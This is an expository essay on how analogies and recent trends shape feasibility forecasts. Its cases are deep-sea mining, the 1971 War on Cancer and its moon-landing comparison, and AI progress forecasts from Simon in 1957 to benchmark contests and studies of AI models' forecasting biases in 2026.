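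The evidence on correction is mixed. Gilovich's participants were influenced by details they should have ignored. Green and Armstrong's experts sometimes made the opposite mistake and moved too far away from their comparisons. In 22 cases, the experts' own forecasts contradicted the analogies they had listed. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Moving away from an analogy can discard useful information, but a number from a wheel of fortune contains none.

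Unlike a number from the wheel, a comparison comes with facts about another case that people can examine. An engineer who hears about the other town's bridge can ask how many cranes the contractor had. Comparing the two bridges may even prompt that question, since Gentner reports that differences between corresponding parts tend to stand out when people line up two cases.

But people can refuse to have that argument. In *The Outside View's Domain*, an invented dialogue on a forum, Plato reasons from sleep and waking to death and life. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato replies that research favours the outside view and accuses him of pointing out differences just to avoid the conclusion. Plato is misusing the research, which is about projects that are similar in the relevant ways.

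A fairer test of whether "anchoring" is the right term would give two groups the same facts about a goal, including a flattering comparison and the reasons it might not apply, and change only the order. If people who heard the comparison first were more hopeful, its position would have mattered as well as its content. None of the experiments above did this. "Anchoring" is a reasonable description of someone who starts from a comparison and hardly revises it, but nobody has yet shown that the cause is the same as when people anchor on numbers.

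The remedies also differ. An estimator loses nothing by not seeing a stray number, but a past success might be the best evidence available, so it makes more sense to show it to her and have her check it.

### Checking an analogy

Someone who hears that a goal is feasible because people have achieved something similar can take four steps:

1. Name the feature that made the earlier success possible.
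2. Ask whether the new goal has that feature.
3. Look for failures that share the same likeness.
4. Make the forecast again and see how far it has moved.

One example is the argument that companies can profitably mine metals from the deep seabed because they have long produced oil from beneath it. The metals are in nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the sea floor. Both industries need ships, long pipes and machines that work under great pressure.

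Offshore oil is profitable largely because pressure in the rock drives the oil towards the well, so an installation that stays in one place can bring it up for years. Nodules don't flow, so a machine has to crawl across the sea floor to collect them and move on as soon as it has cleared a patch. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a ship can hold its position above a few kilometres of water and lift material through a pipe, but not the claim that mining nodules would be profitable.

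Failures are easy to find. In the 1970s, several groups of companies also used ships and long pipes to lift nodules from the Pacific seabed in trials, but none opened a commercial mine.

Some invented figures show why the failures matter. Suppose an analyst gives a new kind of venture at sea a 20% chance of making a profit, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She finds that 90% of profitable ventures used ships and long pipes, but so did 80% of unprofitable ones. Her new odds are

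0.25 × 0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 0.28

or a chance of about 22%. If she had looked only at the successes, she would have seen the likeness in nine out of ten and might have thought it strong evidence. Now suppose that 90% of the profitable ventures, but only 20% of the others, brought up something that flowed to a fixed installation. A venture with that feature would have odds of 0.25 × 0.90 / 0.20, and so a chance of about 53%. Nodule mining lacks the feature, so its odds are 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.80, and its chance is about 3%.

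Analysts seldom have such figures. Without them, finding that the feature is missing only removes the support the comparison gave, so the estimate should go back to 20%. The goal might still be feasible for another reason, such as a much cheaper collecting machine.

Discouraging comparisons need the same check. Someone who cites the trials of the 1970s to argue that nodule mining will never be profitable should explain what stopped the companies that ran them. If it was low metal prices, their failure is weak evidence about a decade when prices are three times as high.

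## The War on Cancer and the moon landing

In July 1969, two American astronauts walked on the moon, meeting a goal President Kennedy had set eight years earlier. Within months, campaigners for medical research were arguing that a country that could reach the moon could also cure cancer. Congress passed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and people came to call the effort that followed the "War on Cancer". Writers often cite the episode as a case of overrated feasibility because cancer is still the second leading cause of death in the United States, but the people involved promised quite different things.

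### Who promised a cure by 1976

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, was the campaign's main organiser. In the late 1960s she read a book by Solomon Garb, a Denver doctor who wanted the government to make a cure for cancer a national goal. According to Rettig's history of the Act, *Cancer Crusade* (1977), Garb concluded from the space programme that money could buy scientific talent, that an agency did better if it reported directly to the president, and that a clearly defined goal helped enormously.

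Lasker, Garb and others formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which ran a full-page newspaper advertisement on 9 December 1969 headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". The advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber said the country lacked only the will, and the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the moon. The same advertisement mentioned that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer.

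| Date | Who | Stated goal | Date for reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | Citizens Committee | Conquer cancer | 1976, put as a question |
| March 1970 | Senator Ralph Yarborough, proposing an expert panel | Cures for the major forms of cancer | 1976 |
| July and August 1970 | House and Senate, in a concurrent resolution | Conquest of cancer | 1976 |
| December 1970 | Yarborough's panel | Conquest of cancer | "The earliest possible time" |
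| January 1971 | President Nixon | Conquer cancer | None |
| December 1971 | Congress, in the National Cancer Act | Advance the national effort against cancer | None |

Congress made the firmest promise when both houses unanimously adopted a resolution calling the conquest of cancer a crusade "to be accomplished by 1976", the country's bicentennial. The resolution had no binding force. Scientists kept quiet about it, and Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called it preposterous.

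Nixon was more careful. In his *1971 Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union*, he asked for an extra $100 million and for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". He mentioned 1976 in that speech, but not as a date for a cure. In May he told reporters that a cure would not necessarily come quickly, though "it will not fail because of lack of money", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript.

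Congress was also cautious in *The National Cancer Act of 1971*. It authorised about $1.59 billion over three years and said only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors could prevent and treat cancer better. When Nixon signed the act, he conceded in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* that the rate of progress in medical research "cannot be predicted with confidence". Two weeks before the signing, Benno Schmidt, the investor who had chaired Yarborough's panel, warned in a speech against "false hopes or false expectations". The Cancer Letter reprinted the speech in *Cancer reflects on progress* (2021).

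Later writers often make the promises sound bolder. Aberlin, in *Shooting for the Moon*, places Nixon's sentence about the atom and the moon at the signing ceremony in December. Nixon said it in January, and by December he was warning against false hopes. An essay on the history site Bunk, *Richard Nixon's War on Cancer Has Lessons for Biden's New Push*, gives the Act's aim as eradicating cancer, which goes well beyond its wording. Nixon never promised a cure by 1976, but later critics didn't invent that date.

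The warnings probably did little to lower expectations. Most people would have read "You can cure cancer" as a forecast, since they tend to treat possible outcomes as probable. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, a short history of Lasker's campaigns, concludes that the rhetoric made the public expect breakthroughs that never came, and that Lasker lost some of her political influence as a result.

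### What rocket engineers knew in 1961

When Kennedy set his goal, engineers could already calculate the path to the moon and the fuel a spacecraft would need. They still had to invent a great deal, including a landing craft and a way to dock two spacecraft in orbit, and nobody was sure how firm the moon's surface was. But they could state in advance what each part had to do, then build it and test it. Everyone also agreed that success meant landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them back alive.

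Cancer researchers in 1971 had no such list of parts. Doctors distinguished nearly a hundred varieties of cancer, all involving cells that multiply out of control and spread. For most varieties, nobody knew what made the cells start multiplying this way. Many scientists suspected viruses, but according to Rettig, the scientific section of the panel's report offered only unconfirmed hypotheses about viruses in human cancer. The section listed 103 areas of promise, 23 of them in immunology. A research director could use such a list to decide what to study, but not to estimate how long the research would take.

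The goal was also unclear. "Conquering cancer" could mean curing every patient, curing the major forms, or making cancer as rare as polio, the sense used in the advertisement. Each of these combines several goals. If ten major forms each had an 80% chance of a cure by 1976, independently of the others, the chance of curing all ten would be about 11%. A discovery that worked against every form would improve those odds a lot, but nobody was close to one.

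Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, used the campaigners' comparison to argue against them. According to the National Library of Medicine, he said that an all-out effort to find a cure would be like trying to land on the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer hospital in New York, makes the same point in the hospital's *Mission Possible*. He says NASA had the physics it needed when it planned the Apollo missions, whereas cancer researchers still don't understand all of the basic science.

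This is a good objection to the deadline but not to trying, because researchers can make progress without a theory, even though they can't schedule it. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. By 1971, surgeons were curing many tumours they caught early, and people could avoid most lung cancers by not smoking, though nobody knew how smoke turned a cell cancerous.

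The economist Richard Nelson examined the comparison more generally in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). Americans kept asking why a country that could land people on the moon couldn't improve schools and reduce crime in its poor city districts, and usually blamed a lack of will, money or organisation. Nelson thought the moon landing had been an unusually manageable problem because the goal was clear, engineers had strong knowledge to build on, and few people stood to lose if they succeeded. In later essays he stressed that know-how advances very unevenly across fields, so success in one is little evidence about another.

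As with the moon landing, hardly anyone stood to lose from a cure for cancer, but the comparison was misleading because the knowledge needed for a cure was missing. It was also misleading for prevention, for a different reason. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but the tobacco companies had a great deal to lose if people quit smoking.

### Critics said so before the vote

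Several people pointed out flaws in the comparison at Senate hearings in March 1971, before the deadline had passed. Rettig reports that John Cooper, the president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told the senators that medicine lacked the kind of understanding that had made the space programme and the atomic bomb possible. Senator Peter Dominick said that the necessary breakthroughs "cannot be forced".

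Senator Claiborne Pell then asked whether researchers would have conquered cancer if the government had spent the moon programme's budget on it over the previous decade. "Absolutely no," said Robert Marston, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". His answer points to the main weakness of Farber's claim. Extra money helps engineers reach a goal sooner if they already know how to reach it, but otherwise much of it may pay for large projects that lead nowhere.

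These witnesses had a stake in the bill that could have made them too pessimistic, just as Lasker's hopes could have made her too optimistic. The bill would have moved cancer research out of Marston's NIH into a new agency, and Senator Edward Kennedy got Cooper to agree that medical schools depended heavily on NIH grants. However, the panel's own scientific section largely supported their account of the state of the science.

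Kennedy replied that a separate agency could still pursue many approaches at once. On this reading, the space programme was only a model of good administration, and Spiegelman's objection doesn't apply, because an agency can be well run while its scientists look for basic laws. But this is a much smaller claim than Farber's, since good administration alone doesn't bring a cure close. Congress eventually left the National Cancer Institute inside the NIH but let it send its budget directly to the president.

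### What happened to the death rate

Nobody had conquered cancer by 1976, and the best way to measure progress isn't obvious. Rettig reports that fewer than one patient in five lived for five years after treatment in 1930, compared with one in three by the late 1950s. But Rettig also reports that the age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, rose from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968.

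Survival figures can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70. If his doctor finds it when he is 67, he dies within five years of the diagnosis. If a new test finds it when he is 64, he counts as a five-year survivor, though he still dies at 70.

In *Progress against Cancer?* (1986), the best-known early assessment, John Bailar and Elaine Smith measured progress by the age-adjusted death rate, which had risen by about 9% between 1962 and 1982. They concluded that the country was losing the war against cancer and that researchers should put more effort into prevention and less into treatment.

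Defenders of the programme replied that research had not yet had time to work. A laboratory finding may take ten years or more to become a common treatment, and many of the people who died in 1982 had fallen ill years before. That is a fair defence of the research, but if eleven years were too few for new research to affect the death rate, there was no hope of meeting the deadline to make cancer rare in five.

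The death rate peaked in 1991, only five years after Bailar and Smith's article, and had fallen by about a third by 2023. The American Cancer Society estimates in *Cancer Statistics, 2026* that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. Bailar and Smith had described the past correctly, but anyone who took their article as proof that the rate couldn't be brought down was too pessimistic.

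The American Cancer Society mainly credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment for the fall in cancer deaths. In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts*, Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) used statistical models to estimate that these three causes prevented 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. About 57% of these were lung cancer deaths avoided through reduced smoking. Prevention and screening together accounted for about 80%, and treatment for the other 20%. The study left out leukaemias and lymphomas, for which drugs have made a large difference, so treatment's share across all cancers is probably somewhat higher.

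Smoking also explains much of the earlier rise, since lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking. The overall death rate is therefore the right measure of whether the country conquered cancer, but a poor measure of the research that Congress paid for, because it would have risen in the 1970s even if the research had gone very well and fallen after 1991 even if the research had discovered little.

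### Was the money wasted?

The predicted date was wrong and the comparison to the moon landing was weak, but the research may still have been worth paying for. A funder can reasonably back work that will take forty years, as long as she doesn't expect results in five.

Thompson calls the Act an investment that paid off. He cites the discovery by Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop, within ten years of the signing, that normal human cells contain genes that can cause cancer. Thompson ran a cancer centre, so he had an interest in defending the Act, and the two scientists might have made their discovery without it. Even so, the discovery was the kind of basic knowledge that Spiegelman had said was missing, and researchers have since designed drugs that act on such genes. Supporters had promoted the programme as an engineering project, but its most valuable results were probably in basic science.

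Others think the government could have spent the same money better. The National Library of Medicine notes complaints that the National Cancer Institute kept favouring basic research over prevention and early detection. Goddard and colleagues' figures partly support those critics, though they don't show how many more people would have quit smoking if the government had spent more on persuading them.

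Lasker's supporters could also say that nobody tried what they had asked for. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, while cancer funding barely kept up with inflation in the 1970s. So the missed date doesn't prove that an Apollo-sized budget would have failed, though Marston's answer to Pell gives a reason to think it would have, at least by 1976.

### Did the advocates believe it?

Advocates who promised a cure for cancer overrated its feasibility only if they believed the promise. If they knew a cure was far off, they were misleading the public to win funding, as some planners of large projects may do.

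Some evidence suggests that the belief was sincere. Farber had produced the first remissions in children with acute leukaemia, and by 1970 the typical survival time in many clinics had risen from four months to three years. But his success was a poor guide to other cancers, because leukaemia is a cancer of the blood-forming cells, whereas almost 90% of human cancers are carcinomas, which start in the tissue that covers the body and lines its organs. Lasker had lost her husband to cancer in 1952 and spent decades campaigning against the disease. Yarborough, according to Rettig, remembered experts assuring him that a billion dollars a year would lead to an understanding of the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. He also mentioned 1976 when he opened the panel's first meeting, which was not public.

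Other evidence suggests they used the promise as a tool. Luke Quinn, a professional lobbyist, wrote the advertisement. The panel settled its main recommendations nearly two months before it finished the scientific section, and Rettig thinks that section was meant to make the recommendations look legitimate. Yarborough hoped the report would help him win re-election.

The date looks more like a slogan than an estimate, since a forecast based on the state of the research would be unlikely to land exactly on a national anniversary. It also didn't fit the advocates' own figures. The panel proposed raising spending gradually to between $800 million and $1 billion a year by 1976. If a cure would take a decade at $1 billion a year, as Yarborough's experts had said, it should have been expected around 1986.

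Lasker and Farber probably believed that a cure was close, but picked 1976 because it would appeal to politicians. Motivated reasoning could also explain their optimism, because someone who badly wants a cure can treat a few real successes as proof that the rest will soon follow. A private letter in which one of them gave a later date would be better evidence than these inferences.

### The Cancer Moonshots

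Politicians kept using the comparison. In January 2016 President Obama put Vice President Biden in charge of a new "moonshot" and said, "Let's make America the country that cures cancer once and for all" (quoted in Aberlin). He gave no date, and the official aim was to make ten years' worth of progress in five. That is hard to check because nobody can say how much progress ten ordinary years would have brought.

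When Biden relaunched the programme as president in 2022, he set a measurable goal of cutting the death rate from cancer by at least half within 25 years. He also spoke, much more vaguely, of ending "cancer as we know it". Halving the rate by 2047 would require it to fall by about 2.7% a year. From 1991 to 2023 it fell by about 1.3% a year on average, a pace that would cut it by only 28% in 25 years. Biden's goal therefore requires progress about twice as fast as before, which is ambitious but far more modest than making cancer as rare as polio.

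This goal has already become more ambitious in the retelling. The introduction to an article in Nautilus' *Biology Beyond* (2022) describes the aim as halving annual deaths, which would be much harder than halving the death rate. About 318,000 Americans died of cancer in the year before the 1969 advertisement. More than 600,000 now die of it each year because the population has grown and aged, even though the age-adjusted rate is lower.

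## Forecasts of AI progress, 1957 to 2026

The campaigners who chose the date for conquering cancer were mostly not researchers. The best-known early forecasts in artificial intelligence came from people who were building the systems, but they were also too optimistic. Since 2021, forecasters have often expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did.

### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, helped write one of the first programs that could prove mathematical theorems. In 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, that contained four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length.

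| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is the world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem from the 1930s |
| Critics accept music by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers composed music, but it had no such reputation by 1967 |
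| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | Many psychologists compared minds to computers, but most theories were not programs |

In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Computers took 40 years to beat the chess champion. The last two predictions are harder to score because, for example, Simon didn't say how many critics had to like the music.

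When a professor asked about the chess prediction decades later, Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, advised him to read the whole article to understand the reasons for it. The article based the prediction on what programs could already do and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". One program had learned to tell two written characters apart, another played fairly good checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon also warned that there were still very few successful examples.

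Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this forecast to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) traces it to 1960. The forecast was wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with the full range of human abilities, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

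But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant may still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon could have expected people to go on driving bulldozers even if machines could drive them too. So the passage makes his forecast about jobs more modest, but not necessarily his forecast of what machines would be able to do.

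Other pioneers kept moving their predicted dates. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. The two goals weren't quite the same, but the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

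One famous forecast from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found many errors in the article, including the name "Ronald" for Alan Turing, so the quotation is poor evidence of what anyone believed.

Some researchers were less optimistic. *Michie Survey*, from the forecast-collecting project AI Impacts, describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later still. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that almost three-quarters of these forecasts had not yet failed when it was written. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic, though the rest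 may yet prove too pessimistic.

### Success with a first step

Hubert Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, attacked the field's optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He accused researchers of treating early success as the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence, though a method can make progress toward a goal without being able to reach it. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy.

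If a program looks for proofs by trying every possible sequence of steps, its success with short proofs is very weak evidence that it can find long ones. Suppose it has ten options at each step and checks a million sequences per second. It can check all 100,000 sequences of five steps in a tenth of a second. For a proof of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and checking them all would take about three million years.

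If researchers find a rule that leaves only two sensible options at each point, the program needs about a second for the long proof. The goal may still be feasible, but the date depends on when somebody finds that rule, and a forecaster can't predict that from any number of short proofs.

Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report half a century later and judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits he can't know whether they would have persuaded him then. Many AI researchers at the time were unimpressed. Seymour Papert of MIT subtitled his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), "A Budget of Fallacies". Muehlhauser thinks the few replies often misrepresented Dreyfus, but Dreyfus caused some of the confusion by writing that digital computers couldn't do certain things when he meant computers programmed with the methods of the day.

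Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, drew that distinction more clearly in 1961. He suggested that translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. Today's neural networks, which learn from examples, fit that description fairly well, though they run on ordinary digital hardware. Even if Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s, no one could infer from that how long the goal would take, because researchers could switch methods.

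### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. In 34 of them (about 36%), the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A common explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current career.

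Another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, had less support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates rests on a mistake, though people still repeat it. Of 62 "expert" predictions, 21 were in the 16-to-25-year range, as were 13 of the 33 others. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

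Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) researchers are those who work directly on human-level AI.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He still sees a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the last, but he calls the data incredibly sparse. The groups differ quite a lot, which is the opposite of the original finding.

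AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that estimates of the remaining time are distributed much the same way in older forecasts as in newer ones, apart from the very oldest. This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning from events, because learning should have changed their estimates over the decades.

A more basic limitation of the data is that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so none of the 95 predictions could have come true or turned out too late. Fifteen had failed and the rest were still open. A collection like this can reveal only errors of optimism, however good the forecasters are.

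The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from an edited version and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992. Most researchers had learned from the earlier failures and seldom discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. The commercial boom of the 1980s mainly involved programs for narrow tasks, such as one that configured computer orders and saved its owner about $40 million a year.

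### When forecasters expected too little

To detect errors in both directions, we need forecasts we can check within a few years. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in 2021 that offered prizes for predicting the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time could solve 6.9% of them.

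The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI systems made nearly as much progress in one year as the forecasters had expected in four. On a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best system got 67.5%. Both scores were outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

The forecasters had been too pessimistic about mathematics, but they overestimated how much scores would rise on a test of recognising pictures altered to fool the system.

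The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives some reasons to trust the results more than earlier ones. Participants may have spent more time thinking and writing about their answers, and they had an incentive to be accurate.

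Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress across four questions that had resolved by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results about a 10% chance, and experts about 25%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that score in July 2025.

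The forecasters' four errors may not be independent, because better language models raised scores on all the tests at once. However, forecasters in the earlier Berkeley contest had made similar errors, and in 2026 the institute again concluded from benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

AI researchers have also moved their long-range dates closer. In 2016 they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers a similar question in 2023, and the date for a 50% chance was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey.

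The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that could do every task better than people. A machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the two dates should have been close. With a gap this large, neither date can be a precise measure of what researchers believe.

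On the forecasting site Metaculus, however, the predicted dates for general AI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, even though benchmark scores kept rising. The two trends may be consistent, because a system's test scores can improve more than its usefulness at work.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use the tools for. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards they still believed that the tools had saved them about 20% of their time. The trial used tools from early 2025 and large projects that the programmers knew well, so the slowdown may not apply to newer tools or other work. The programmers were too optimistic about the tools at a time when forecasters were still underestimating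 AI's benchmark scores.

### What could cause errors in both directions?

A general optimism bias should push all forecasts the same way, so it can't explain this record by itself. It might have affected Simon, who had a stake in the field, but not outsiders forecasting a test score. Yet the experts in the 2022 tournament were closer to the results than the superforecasters, who had less of a stake in AI. Perhaps the experts knew more, or perhaps their hopes partly offset some other error.

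People who anchor on the recent pace of progress will be too optimistic if progress slows down and too pessimistic if it speeds up. Simon gave the field's recent speed as a reason for his predictions. Shannon warned of the opposite error in 1963. He said people usually predict too little because they extend a straight line into the future, whereas technology tends to grow exponentially.

The MATH forecasts only partly fit the anchoring explanation. Forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 percentage points in the first year. At that pace, the score would have reached about 30% after four years, but they predicted 52%. They therefore expected progress to speed up, but not by enough. This resembles adjusting too little from a starting number, though they may not have known what larger language models would be able to do. Recent progress also carries real information about the near future, so it isn't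 a false anchor.

This explanation is also too easy to apply to every error afterwards, by saying that progress sped up or slowed down. An experiment could test it by showing two groups different periods of the same record.

Selection can make public forecasts too optimistic even if nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose 100 researchers give estimates for the arrival of human-level AI that are spread evenly from 10 to 110 years away, with an average of 60. If only the 20 with the shortest estimates give interviews and write books, the public will hear an average estimate of 20 years.

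There is some evidence of such an effect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 public statements since 2000 in one collection. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. But people who work on human-level AI may also know more about it, and AI Impacts accepts that the figures can't rule this out.

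AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that surveys should suffer less from selection, because answering one takes little effort and is usually anonymous. The scientists in the 1972 poll were much more cautious than the famous optimists. But selection of the most hopeful speakers can't explain the underestimates since 2021. Superforecasters earn that name mainly on short-range political and economic questions, where expecting little change is often right, so the tournament may have favoured people who were too cautious about AI, though this is a guess.

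Forecasters may also underestimate progress toward goals that are easy to measure, because a laboratory can aim directly at a benchmark and see within hours whether a change has helped. It can't do that with a goal like "understands mathematics". But chess is as easy to measure as any benchmark, and Simon and Newell's forecast was 30 years too early. The test with altered pictures also had a clear score, and progress on it was slower than forecasters expected.

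Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from more work and money, and people can forecast it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when it will come. Simon and Newell may have expected grind where the field still needed new ideas. By 2021 researchers could raise many benchmark scores by training larger models on more data, so forecasters who were waiting for a new idea would have expected too little progress. The distinction explains errors in both directions better than a general bias does, but only in hindsight, because a forecaster using it in advance would have to know whether the field already has the ideas it needs.

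### Asking AI models what is feasible

People have begun to ask AI models which research is likely to succeed. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances made between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked the models whether a given result would appear by a given date, and included altered results that had not appeared. On advances made after their training data ended, the models were right about 45% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

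Most models were much better at choosing the method behind an advance from four options than at predicting whether researchers would report a particular result by a given date. GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time, but its predictions about results were unreliable.

Wu and colleagues also note that someone who always answered "no" would have been right 57% of the time. That comparison may be unfair to the models, because the reported accuracies combine each claim with its reversed version, so always answering "no" should score 50%. Many of the questions were also very detailed, such as whether a new type of drug would strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without certain side effects, and a model can misjudge such questions and still judge broader goals well.

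The models were overconfident about feasibility, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. But their date predictions were too pessimistic, with medians between four months and more than two years too late.

Some of that lateness may come from the choice of questions, which covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten similar discoveries were each equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2034, a sound forecaster would name the middle of that period for all of them. She would look too pessimistic if researchers tested her only on the one or two that had arrived by March 2026.

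One question avoided this problem because nobody knew the answer yet. Wu and colleagues told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. A system passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

People judged the feasibility of 100 advances in AI correctly 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which had the same background material. GPT-4o was the only model compared with people, and it is much older than the best models in the study. The people also answered after the advances had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have remembered more than they realised.

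In *OptimismBench* (2026), Cho and Koshiyama looked for bias without waiting for results. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, which should add up to 100%. They scored the answers with this formula:

skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

A positive result counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive averages, up to 16.6 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones.

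The labels are misleading because the formula adds the model's estimated chances of success and failure and subtracts 100. If a project has even odds, a model that answers 60% for each gets +20 and counts as optimistic, though it has overstated failure as much as success. A model that answers 90% for success and 10% for failure gets 0, though it greatly overstates the chance of success. The main score can't tell such cases apart, but Cho and Koshiyama also look at the two chances separately, which helps.

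The results show that most of the models gave inconsistent answers. The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated how often such attempts succeed, because the models repeated that figure. This is a good reason to give a model the record of similar projects, as long as those projects are comparable. A user can also ask for the chances of both success and failure, and distrust the answers if they don't add up to 100%.

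Telling a model to think for longer seems to help less. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on management decisions with and without irrelevant details, and found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce their biases. He scored each shift in their answers from −1 to +1, with positive scores for shifts in the direction people usually show. Irrelevant numbers moved the models' estimates by +0.163 on average, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale.

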